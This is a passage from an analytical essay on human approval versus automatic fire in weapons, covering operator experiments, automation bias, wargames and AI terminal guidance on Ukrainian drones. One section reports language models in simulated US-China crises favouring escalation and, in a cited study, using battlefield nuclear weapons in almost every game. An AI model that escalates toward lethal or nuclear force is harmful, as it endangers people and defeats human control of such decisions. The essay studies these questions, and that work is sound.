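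The reply is that people now exercise their judgment when they write the rules. Galluch told Scharre that the aim is always that "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even when the computer launches it. A captain who has hours to consider the enemy's missiles, the local air routes and when friendly jets will return may decide better than one who has 20 seconds and a shouted report. On the Vincennes, the crew's understanding of the airliner got worse in the minutes before the ship fired.

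But a decision about a class of targets can't account for what is unusual about one of them. The CNAS report illustrates this with Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds. The person who launches it has decided that radars in that area are worth attacking, but cannot consider whether a particular radar stands among houses. A captain who activates Auto-Special makes a similar choice about low, fast objects, but has more control than Harpy's operator because the crew can watch the engagement and cut power to the ship's launchers.

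A mistake in a rule can also do more damage than one mistaken approval. An operator who misidentifies a jet may fire at it but recognize the next, while a system following a faulty rule will fire at every aircraft that fits the rule until someone intervenes. More than one missile may launch before anyone notices. Ships that use the same rule will share its fault, although writing rules for each ship makes this less likely.

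Making the decision earlier does not guarantee that anyone thinks about it, either. A captain who activates a standard package without asking what is in the air approves many of the computer's choices at once without judging them. The review board and the tests are meant to prevent this, but most of what is publicly known about how seriously crews take them comes from Galluch.

The rule's assumptions must also still be true when the ship fires. A crew can test a rule for months and still be wrong about which aircraft are in the sky on a given evening, as the Gettysburg's crew was.

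## What experiments with operators show

In a simulator, researchers can give similar people the same attack and change only the control mode. Combat records cannot show how a crew would have done under a different form of control. Researchers can also count the wrong shots that people stopped, a figure that armies and navies rarely publish. The main drawback is small samples, since three of the experiments below had only 12 participants each.

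### Approval against veto control

Much of this research is about drones, because the US military wants one person to supervise several at once. Researchers call it "management by consent" when the operator must approve each shot, and "management by exception" when the system fires unless the operator vetoes it.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones under different forms of control. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed this work in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* and reported that per-shot approval produced the best performance scores, the best situational awareness and the most trust. They took a 2004 follow-up as further evidence that more automation made performance worse. But Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, wrote that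 the follow-up found no difference, so neither account shows veto control outperforming per-shot approval.

Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment at MIT. They recruited 12 people with military, flying or drone experience, and each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defenses. The drones flew themselves, but each of the 19 targets had a short firing window. New threats, targets and orders interrupted the plan 7 times in a quiet half-hour session and 13 times in a busy one. Three people used each version of the controls.

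| Version | What the computer did | Who fired |
|---|---|---|
| Text table | Listed deadlines and the next expected action | The operator |
| Timeline | Showed the same information as a colored chart | The operator |
| Timeline with advice | Also predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule | The operator |
| Veto control | Armed and fired by itself | The computer, unless the operator stopped it within about 30 seconds |

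In the quiet session, all four versions scored about the same. In the busy session, veto control did significantly better than the timeline with advice, but not significantly better than the text table or the plain timeline.

The advice seems to have caused the trouble by highlighting future bottlenecks. Operators kept asking their superiors to move deadlines while drones that needed attention waited. They treated a bottleneck predicted 15 minutes ahead as just as certain as one predicted 5 minutes ahead.

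The other three versions all used per-shot approval, so a researcher who had compared veto control only with the timeline with advice would have concluded that approval reduces performance. With a plainer screen, any loss was too small to measure. But with three people per version, the experiment could detect only large differences, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for veto control.

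### Where the seconds went

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report on the experiment, gives the time the drones spent waiting for a person. The drones waited least under veto control, but only the difference from the text table was statistically significant. The researchers also sorted the waiting by cause.

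| Why a drone was waiting | Quiet session | Busy session |
|---|---|---|
| The operator had not noticed that it needed attention | 63% | 72% |
| The operator was dealing with another drone | 5% | 11% |
| The operator was planning or entering its command | 32% | 17% |

In this experiment, operators' scores were strongly linked to how long requests waited unnoticed (a correlation of −0.89). They were only weakly linked to the time operators took to look at a target and press a button, shown in the last row (−0.26, which could be chance). Debates about approval usually concern this second delay, but it was the smaller of the two. Part of the stronger link is built in, because an operator who missed a target lost points and also had 30 seconds of waiting added. Even so, the result suggests that the share of real threats lost to approval depends more on whether the operator notices the request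 than on how fast they answer it. Similarly, nobody in the combat center of the Stark noticed the jet turning toward the ship.

Veto control did not free the operators' attention, either. Commanders sent them questions by text message throughout, and operators using veto control answered about as slowly as those using the text table and more slowly than those using the other two versions. Mitchell and colleagues thought operators who no longer fired the weapons had to work harder to keep track of what was going on.

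Overloaded operators coped in two ways. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, flew another through a danger area and missed six targets. A crew that has to approve more shots than it can handle may do better by deliberately ignoring some of them.

How many weapons one person can supervise depends heavily on how much work each one requires. Cummings and colleagues describe a test in which people redirected Tomahawk cruise missiles already in flight. Performance fell significantly when they had 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put the limit at about five for drones attacking air defenses, because the operator has more to do for each drone.

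### How many wrong shots people stop

The MIT experiment also gives a rough figure for the share of wrong shots that a person stops. Superiors occasionally withdrew a target from the plan and told the operator by text message, with an audible alert. An operator who missed the message would attack the target or let the computer attack it.

Operators wrongly attacked a withdrawn target once in the quiet session, out of about 24 chances (two per person), and seven times in the busy one, out of about 36 (three per person). They therefore avoided about 96% of the possible wrong attacks in the quiet session and 81% in the busy one. The true shares are probably lower, because some operators never got a drone to the withdrawn target and so had no chance to attack it.

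If human approval stopped 81% of false engagements, then on the 2003 Patriot totals it would do more good than harm as long as it let through fewer than about 1 in 6 real threats (assuming F = L and perfect interceptors). But the people in this experiment received a clear message that the target was wrong, and the crew that shot down the Tornado did not.

Cummings and Mitchell attributed the wrong attacks under veto control to automation bias, and the summary of the full report lists them as a drawback of that mode. The data barely support this. The statistical test found no sign of a difference between the four versions (p = 0.878), and people using the text table, who fired every shot themselves, made more of these mistakes than people using the two timelines. The experiment shows more clearly that busy people overlook messages in any mode. The 30-second veto window, twice as long as Patriot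 operators had in automatic mode, did not prevent the mistakes.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested whether people notice when the machine is wrong. Twelve pilots flew a simulator where they had to follow a flight path, respond to warning lights and gauges, and attack about one ground target a minute. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and chose the weapon, and the pilot released it. In another, the computer did everything, and the pilots had to report afterwards how many targets it had destroyed correctly.

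In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of the six targets. When it was also firing by itself, 11 of 12 pilots noticed the error. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The pilots also had unusually good reason to pay attention, since they knew that someone would ask them for the count.

Pilots followed the flight path more accurately when the computer fired by itself, but they responded to the warning lights and gauges faster when they released the weapon themselves (3.28 seconds against 3.81). Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release, which seems stronger than the evidence allows, because he admits that there is no easy way to weigh responding half a second faster against steering less accurately. Pilots handled nearly all of the targets correctly with or without help, so the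 experiment could not show whether approving each shot made the attacks better or worse.

#### When the machine is usually right

People check a machine's proposals much less when those proposals are usually right. In a 2006 study by Dunlap's team, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues summarize, operators supervised four, six or eight simulated attack drones. The drones proposed targets and routes, which the operator could accept, reject or replace. Operators got into the habit of "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". With more automation, the drones destroyed more things that were not targets, although the operators could have refused every one of those attacks. Cummings's earlier laboratory work also found that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system is unreliable.

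These results can be reconciled with Hancock's. His pilots saw the computer fail on one target in six and were expecting a question about it, while Dunlap's operators had learned that checking was usually wasted effort. The share of errors that a person catches therefore falls as people come to trust the machine, as it did among Patriot crews, so planners cannot treat it as fixed.

Trust also varies with the operator's role. In research by Ruff's team, people trusted the system less when it became less reliable and they had more drones to supervise, but trusted it more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. Operators' trust in a weapon needs to rise and fall with its actual accuracy, and a high trust rating does not show that it does.

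Operators can also reject correct advice, as people often did in the 2026 analysis of 41,000 decisions. Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice affect opposite sides of the break-even rule, so telling operators to be more skeptical reduces the first error but may increase the second.

### The Navy's program after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). It studied the officers in a ship's combat information center who decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes baseline tests in which experienced officers worked through busy peacekeeping scenarios close to shore. The tests indicated that even these officers were "not well served" by the displays of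 the time.

The team then built a prototype display with six modules, based on two ways experienced people make decisions. They recognize a situation as a familiar type and respond as they have before, or they build an explanation that fits the evidence and look for facts that do not fit. The Vincennes crew believed the aircraft was a diving F-14, but nobody looked up the altitude reading that conflicted with this. A screen that set out the evidence for and against an attack would have shown Rogers's adviser that the aircraft was climbing, without his having to ask.

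*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes plans for the program's final phase. After seven years of work, the program aimed to derive principles for combining training with decision aids. The combination matters because a display designed around expert habits may do little for a crew that has not yet formed those habits.

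TADMUS researchers treated the quality of a person's decision as something engineers can change, which makes the program relevant to approval even though it did not compare people with an automatic mode. If a better screen helps people catch a larger share of false targets, a comparison of approval and automation that used the old screen understates what approval can do. The poor results for the timeline with advice at MIT suggest that a more elaborate screen can also make performance worse.

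### Students at screens and crews under fire

Volunteers in a laboratory are not a crew under attack, but the difference in experience is smaller than it may seem. The MIT participants averaged 26 years old and included officer cadets and active-duty troops. They trained for up to two hours, and two needed an extra practice session. The officer who fired at the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

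The larger difference between the experiments and real service is in boredom and fear. The experimental sessions lasted between 4 and 30 minutes, and something was nearly always happening, while a Patriot crew may wait for days without any activity. Hancock acknowledged that his trials were probably too short, and his targets too frequent, for the pilots' attention to fade as it would in service. Laboratory figures for the share of errors caught are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

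In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers using M16 rifles and live ammunition had to decide quickly whether to fire at friendly or enemy targets. They wore goggles that dimmed their sight to varying degrees, and their rifles carried an identification aid that worked either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had a significant effect. The reliability of a machine's advice therefore affects trained soldiers too, though these soldiers were not under fire.

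Serving Patriot soldiers rank the dangers differently from the laboratory researchers. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, averaging 6.9. Automation bias came seventh, at 3.0, just ahead of having one person both manage the system's settings and control its fire.

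This could mean that experiments exaggerate automation bias, but people who accept a machine's output without thinking are also unlikely to notice that they do it. The warrant officers who specialize in the system expressed more concern about automation bias than other soldiers did. The researchers suspected that knowing the system better makes the danger easier to see, though they cautioned that their groups were too small to compare statistically. The top and bottom items on the list may also overlap, since an operator who does not understand the system has little choice but to accept its recommendations.

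Interface design contributes to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The report compares how Airbus and Boeing design their cockpits and concludes that no single design approach is necessarily perfect.

### Whether old automation still tells us anything

Most experiments comparing forms of control date from 2002 to 2013 and used machines far cruder than today's. This matters less than it might, because the researchers often scripted the machine's behavior, including its mistakes. Hancock's pilots, for example, would have seen the same wrong weapon with a modern system, because the error was scripted.

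Better machines make fewer errors, and that probably changes how people respond to them. Suppose that an older system makes 10 false engagements in every 100 and an alert operator stops 8 of them, which leaves 2. A newer system makes only 2, but its operator has stopped checking carefully and catches a tenth of them, which leaves 1.8. The newer machine makes a fifth as many false engagements, but the number that get past the operator barely falls. Human approval now prevents 0.2 false engagements instead of 8, though each approval may take as long as before. These numbers are invented, but the behavior of Dunlap's operators suggests that the effect is real.

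The kind of error may matter as much as the number of errors. An operator who sees the picture itself might catch more mistakes like the taped stop sign than the older experiments suggest.

The results for the West Point cadets suggest that the military may also be able to choose or train people who check recommendations better than average. But the cadets were making single decisions in a study, without the long run of correct recommendations that makes operators check less.

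## What wargames and simulations show

The operator experiments tested people one at a time at a screen. Wargames, in which people make the decisions in a scenario, can add an opponent who reacts, and computer simulations can replay the same battle thousands of times. Either could compare per-shot approval with automatic fire while holding everything else constant, but the published results of the best-known games include no such comparison. Those games mostly tested how closely soldiers steer robots, whether a radio link holds, and how a crisis grows into a war.

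### Soldiers and simulated robot swarms

The warning that the United States will lose if it slows AI to human speed came from System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), the Army and DARPA program in which soldiers kept interrupting simulated robots. SESU gave a company of 200 to 300 soldiers swarms of drones and ground robots that could organize themselves, recognize targets and "deal with them". Breaking Defense noted that in 2020 AI could do this only in the "radically simplified environment" of a simulation.

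The Breaking Defense article does not give the number of simulated battles, the length of the interruptions, or how often each side won, so "we're going to lose" reads as a prediction. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* went further, reporting that interrupted units lost to companies with less human involvement. It credited Breaking Defense for the conference news, but the Breaking Defense article describes no such result. The claim may come from other coverage the magazine used.

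Interrupting a swarm can also mean much more than approving its shots. The panel argued that a machine under constant direction will only do what people can think of. An Army researcher's team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights, in which the software tried many odd tactics, most of them useless, and eventually found some very good ones. That is a reason to let software choose its own routes and formations, which a swarm could do while still waiting for human approval before firing.

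How much a delay hurts one side in a simulated duel depends on how much luck affects which side detects the other first. Suppose two equally good drones hunt each other, and the gap between their detection times follows a bell curve centered on zero.

| Typical gap between detections (standard deviation) | Chance of firing first with no delay | With a 5-second approval | With a 10-second approval |
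|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 50% | 37% | 25% |
| 2 seconds | 50% | Under 1% | Close to 0% |

Requiring human approval will therefore be disastrous in a simulation where both sides have similar sensors over open ground, but it may be only a moderate handicap in one with hills, buildings and bad weather. Breaking Defense did not report which kind of battle SESU simulated.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, saw the research as a sign that partial human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". Peter Singer of the think tank New America cited the precedent of the United States, which opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War but adopted the practice against Japan after Pearl Harbor. If they are right, a peacetime approval rule may not last long enough to affect a major war.

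### Remote control on a tabletop battlefield

In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues at the think tank RAND adapted a commercial board game to a fight between companies of American and Russian troops. They wrote rules for remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, including how enemy jamming would affect them. Participants played a baseline game and then one with the new vehicles.

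Compared with both the autonomous and the crewed vehicles, the remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. Crews also decide when to fire, so this result is evidence against control over a radio link but is little evidence about human judgment. Remote operation also involves far more than approving shots. On the Army's real test vehicles in 2020, one soldier drove by remote control and another aimed the gun. A vehicle that drove itself and needed approval only to fire would need its link much less often.

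Players used the robots as armed scouts, and often as bait. This affects the break-even rule because L, the loss from a missed threat, is much smaller when the enemy destroys an empty vehicle, which costs money but no lives. A commander can therefore make a robot wait for authorization in situations where waiting would be too dangerous for a crewed tank. The argument is weaker if the robot is protecting soldiers nearby.

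The researchers set the engagement statistics themselves, so the size of the disadvantage partly reflects their assumptions about jamming. They presented the games mainly as a way for soldiers and engineers to work out together what such vehicles should be able to do.

### A crisis in the East China Sea

An approval rule can also affect whether a battle happens. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), another RAND study, used a wargame to examine how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis between China and the United States and its allies. Junichi Fukuda described the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute.

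| Stage | China | United States and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Declares that it will impose its will on the region | A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese carrier off from the AI system that supports decisions, with little effect |
| Show of force | Watches | Hold exercises near the Senkaku Islands, with the ships' missile defenses on fully autonomous |
| Blockade | Its AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans see no point in the move, and it fails |
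| Submarine campaign | Tries to keep civilian ships in port and sinks an unmanned Japanese cargo ship | Send forces to hunt the submarines |
| First deaths | Shoots down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft | Sink a Chinese submarine with its crew |
| Missile attack | Fires on the American and Japanese fleets | Suffer damage and casualties, then withdraw out of range |

China declared victory at that point. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

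The United States and Japan mostly kept people making the decisions and exposed machines to the danger. China did roughly the reverse. Fukuda concluded that the American and Japanese approach was less likely to escalate the conflict but left them passive, while China chose when to escalate. The side with more human control lost if the game is judged by who held the sea around the islands.

RAND judged whether the crisis got out of hand, and by that measure China's arrangement looked worse. Its AI made a move that the other side could not interpret, and the deaths aboard its crewed submarine gave it a reason to retaliate. But the first deaths resulted from a decision by the side that had kept humans in charge. RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, though the misunderstandings Fukuda describes concerned blockades and submarine hunts, where a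 few seconds for approval would have made little difference.

The change of measure affects the break-even rule because it can make F, the loss from a false engagement, enormous. On the 2003 Patriot totals, human approval that stopped half of the false engagements but let every real missile through would still be worthwhile if a false engagement were more than nine times as bad as a missed missile. Few commanders would accept that ratio in the middle of a war, but it is easier to defend in a tense peace, when a mistaken shot could start a war. A missed attack on a carrier could also start one, so L, the loss from a missed attack, rises too.

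RAND's players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings to signal resolve. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, had imagined a similar use in a 2019 paper on the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy programs ships to fire on any vessel that runs the blockade. The threat might be more credible because nobody would need to give the order. Removing human approval could then deter an attack, a benefit the break-even rule leaves out. In the RAND game, though, China responded to the autonomous missile defenses only by observing them.

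The game can't isolate the effect of human control, because the two sides differed both in who made decisions and in whose lives were at risk. It was also played only once, by one set of players, and Fukuda cautioned that other players might have produced a different course of events.

### Officials choose a control mode

A larger game at Stanford University, described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing approval directly. In it, 214 national security experts formed 48 teams. Each team played senior US officials advising the president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait.

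The carrier group had a new AI system that linked all of its ships' defenses. Teams could recommend that the AI choose targets and fire, that the AI choose targets and a person fire, or that people do both. They could also recommend holding fire under various conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each team a system that had assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85% or 95 to 99% of the time in tests, and a crew that was either well trained or had only basic training.

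Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended. This is surprising, since a human checker has far more errors to catch when a machine errs 20% of the time than when it errs 2% of the time. The officials may have wanted the same degree of control at either accuracy level, but the game was also too small to detect a moderate effect. If the researchers split the teams evenly, 24 saw each accuracy level, and the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than about 40 percentage points in how often teams chose an option.

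In the second half, the president turned on the automatic system regardless of the team's advice, and a destroyer fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Teams then chose a response. The game therefore tested how officials react to a false engagement and could not test whether human approval would have prevented it.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article, describes a later version of the game, run in the fall of 2025 by the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. Keating played a senior Chinese official. His team had an AI defense system with 95% accuracy in tests and decided to require a person's final order before it fired. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, but only because the game's designers had scripted the failure beforehand, as in the earlier run.

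Every group in Keating's session kept a person in the firing decision, however dangerous the crisis became. Leaders may therefore refuse to use an automatic mode even when they have one. If so, a weapon designed to depend on that mode could perform worse in a real crisis than one with a fast, well-designed approval step. However, Keating's fellow players were congressional-style staffers and China experts, and a ship captain facing an incoming missile might choose differently.

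### When language models play

Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the US-China game by simulating a whole team's discussion. They ran 80 games for each version of the instructions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all favored holding fire unless fired upon more than the humans did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI pick targets while a person fired. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to fire on the Chinese boats and to let the AI fire by itself. The simulated officials rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

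The researchers' aggressiveness score can't show whether the form of control mattered, because it counts automatic fire, AI targeting with a person firing, and entirely human firing as equally aggressive. The findings also changed between versions of the study. In the 2024 conference paper, which covered 107 of the experts, the weapon's stated accuracy influenced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in the larger version it influenced neither.

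These models are now old, but newer ones have not always been more cautious. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports on a study by a researcher named Payne. In 21 games, the models never chose any of eight ways to back down, and they used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game. Keating notes that other researchers have gotten less escalatory advice by changing the instructions. These findings are a reason to keep people in charge of strategy, but they have little bearing on whether a sailor should approve a shot at an incoming missile, because a language model would not handle that task.

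A 2026 critique in War on the Rocks, a defense website, argues that games between language models are not wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to learn how people decide. This objection applies strongly to research on human approval, since a simulated operator who never gets bored cannot show how often a real one stops checking.

### How the assumptions settle the result

Suppose a simulated battery faces 20 missiles and misses 5% of them because it waits for approval. The table shows the results as the modeler adds friendly aircraft and changes how good the computer and the operator are. Interceptors always hit, and except in the last row, a missed missile is as bad as a false engagement.

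| What the modeler assumes | Automatic fire | Per-shot approval | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friendly aircraft | No losses | 1 missed missile | Automatic |
| 100 friendly aircraft, all identified correctly | No losses | 1 missed missile | Automatic |
| The computer mistakes 4% of them for missiles, and the operator stops no shots | 4 false engagements | 1 missed missile, 4 false engagements | Automatic |
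| The same, but the operator stops half | 4 false engagements | 1 missed missile, 2 false engagements | Approval |
| The same, but the operator stops 90% | 4 false engagements | 1 missed missile, 0.4 false engagements | Approval |
| The operator stops half, but a missed missile is five times as bad | 4 false engagements | 1 missed missile, 2 false engagements | Automatic |

In the first two rows, approval can only reduce performance because the model includes no errors for a person to catch, and repeating the runs would not change that. The third row includes errors, but its operator approves everything, so approval still reduces performance. A model with a perfect operator would be equally misleading because it would overstate the benefit of approval.

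In August 2020 an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five simulated one-on-one dogfights run by DARPA. That was strong evidence that software could outfly a person. But the enemy was the only other aircraft in each fight, so the result can't show how the software or the pilot would have treated an airliner or a returning friendly aircraft.

Players in the Stanford game read in their briefing that the AI system was 25 to 30% more effective in combat when fully autonomous, because it could engage targets faster. This was an assumption of the game, and it implies that requiring human approval would reduce the system's effectiveness by about 20 to 23%. The briefing gave no estimate of how many mistaken shots a person would prevent. In its player instructions for a US-China game, the Hoover Institution (2023) asked participants to respect the rules even where they seemed unrealistic,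 so players could not easily challenge the 25 to 30% figure.

Wargames also tend to exaggerate the share of contacts that are real threats. League and Dawson, in a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, point out that games give players a strong bias toward action that real life lacks. Players arrive expecting a war. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, none of the Iranian military aircraft challenged by radio was a real attacker. A game that faithfully reproduced that month would be very dull, but it would put operators in the conditions where false engagements are most likely. Their attention would also fade, making missed threats more likely too.

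Other games dealt with different questions. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomized crisis games that varied what players knew about a rival's AI. A tabletop exercise by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution gave both sides large unmanned forces in a South China Sea crisis. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for unmanned craft even if China refused. Tom Shugart, who convened the exercise, thought the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Neither game can show how much requiring human approval reduces effectiveness in combat.

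### What a fair test would vary

A fair test would use the same weapon and attack and change only the form of control. It would also test a stricter automatic threshold, which might prevent as many false engagements as a person does. It would repeat the comparison under different conditions.

| Condition | Why it could reverse the result |
|---|---|
| Share of contacts that are friendly or civilian | With none, approval has nothing to prevent |
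| The machine's mistakes, including confident ones | Rare or obvious mistakes favor automatic fire |
| What the operator can see or ask | An operator with only the machine's label can add little |
| Warning time and number of simultaneous targets | Short warnings and large attacks make approval slower or impossible |
| Hours of waiting before the attack | Boredom reduces both the mistakes caught and the real threats noticed |
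| Reliability of the link to the approver | A weapon that cannot ask cannot fire |

The test should count missed threats and false engagements separately, because commanders will weigh them differently.

A simulation should also let operators make the unauthorized changes to settings that Hill and Gerras predict. These could include lowering the priority of decisions so that someone else has to make them, or letting the software handle more cases alone. Hill and Gerras argue from examples and psychology and have no data on weapons crews, but a simulator could easily record such changes. A game whose rules forbid them would overstate how much control operators have.

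Sample size is the main practical obstacle. If automatic fire stops 95% of attackers and human-approved fire stops 90%, a test would need about 430 simulated attackers under each form of control to detect the difference reliably. It would need more if the same few crews faced them all, because results from the same crew tend to be similar. False engagements are rarer, so measuring them would take even longer. League and Dawson note that wargames usually consist of a few runs with many uncontrolled variables because organizers lack the resources for more.

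A computer can play those hundreds of attacks overnight, but it needs a model of the operator, and the share of errors that the modeled operator catches has to come from tests on people. Designers could therefore measure how many errors real crews catch in a simulator, then use the results in a much larger simulation. They could also have one opponent face two versions of the defending team. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game with a similar structure, in which the players representing China responded separately to a team of people and to an AI team. That game compared people with AI as national leaders, but the same arrangement would work for two forms of weapon control.

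Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that the US military plans more simulations in which Marines and other service members fight an AI-controlled adversary, with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. A win for the AI would show that it commands well in those scenarios. To measure the effect of human authorization, the organizers would need to have the same AI play again while waiting for a person to authorize its shots, with some friendly and civilian aircraft in the sky.

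## Whether approval can reach the weapon: drones, jamming and large attacks

A person who controls an attack drone by radio both steers it to a target and decides whether it may hit that target. Jamming stops both. Not every drone lost to jamming is lost because a human had to approve the strike, since a person may have already chosen the target and the drone may have crashed only because nobody could steer it. The war in Ukraine helps separate the two jobs, because both armies now use software that takes over the steering and leaves the choice of target to a person.

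### How a drone finishes an attack alone

One of the most common attack drones in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles showing the view from its camera. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on interviews with dozens of officials and manufacturers, describes why these drones often fail. The video can lag by two or three seconds, hills and buildings block the signal, and portable jammers overpower it within 200 to 300 meters of a valuable target. As a result, many pilots lose control of their drones just before impact.

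Automatic terminal guidance adds a camera and a small computer to the drone, which cost $50 to $100 in one version. With a widely used system called VGI-9, the pilot flies toward the target area and watches the signal strength. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Near the target, the pilot finds it in an enlarged window, confirms it and turns on the lock. The software then follows the target's image and steers the drone, even if the link drops. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link lasts.

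The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones that a pilot sent against a warehouse near the border. A Ukrainian crew then tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The pilot and his navigator checked the camera image against a map, agreed on the building and released the drone. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. Nobody knows whether it harmed any soldiers.

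Two people approved that strike before the link failed, but they could not call it off afterward. A drone flying at 100 km/h hits its target about 14 seconds after locking on from 400 meters, or 72 seconds after locking on from 2,000 meters. By the summer of 2025, one Ukrainian company had extended its lock-on range from 400 to 2,000 meters. A longer range makes it easier to approve the target before jamming starts, but it also leaves more time for a civilian to walk near the target after the pilot has lost contact.

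The lock can also leave part of the choice to the software. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot says his system had learned to recognize cars and motorcycles, so he could set an aim point from 2 or 3 km away and it would adjust to the car. This works well on an empty road, but on a busy one the software may lock onto a vehicle the pilot didn't mean to hit.

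### Hit rates with and without guidance

Bondar's paper reports that automatic guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several interviewees from different military units and companies agreed with these figures, but nobody had measured them in a trial. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told her that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. For those pilots, guidance would roughly double the success rate, compared with the "three to four times" in the paper's findings.

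Expectations may have influenced the estimates. In 2024, before the military had bought many AI-guided drones, a Ukrainian official predicted they would have a hit rate of about 80%, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

The best count for drones without guidance comes from Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. He served for six months on a Ukrainian drone team and kept statistics on its sorties. The team hit its target and set off the explosive on 43% of its sorties, or 20 to 30% if he included missions it had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. Most of its targets had already been hit by another weapon, so the team may have had easier shots than most.

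Newer figures come from sellers or from people who cannot verify them. DroneXL (2026) traced the Bumblebee's rate to a sales pamphlet. In 2026 a Russian Telegram channel credited the Hornet, a longer-range American-designed drone, with a success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a republished France 24 report.

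| Source | Who produced the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor, 2024 | A Ukrainian official | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (forecast) |
| CSIS, 2025 | Agreement among interviewees | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Jajcay, 2024–25 | One team's own count | 43% | Not used |
| DroneXL, on the Bumblebee | The manufacturer | Not given | Over 70% |
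| Modern Ghana, on the Hornet | A Russian Telegram channel | Not given | Over 80% |

A captain who integrates new technology into a Ukrainian brigade, along with other technicians, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A skilled pilot may be more accurate than the software when the signal is good, but can't fly the drone without a signal.

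Jajcay's count suggests that a reliable link alone could produce much of the gain. Enemy jamming caused 31% of his team's sorties to fail, and interference from other drones and Ukraine's own jammers caused about 6% more to fail. If none of those drones had lost contact and they had hit as often as the rest, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%. That is close to the bottom of Bondar's range, with no change in who chose the targets.

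A person chose the target in both the guided and unguided attacks that Bondar describes. Her hit rates are therefore strong evidence for automating the steering but no evidence for removing approval.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

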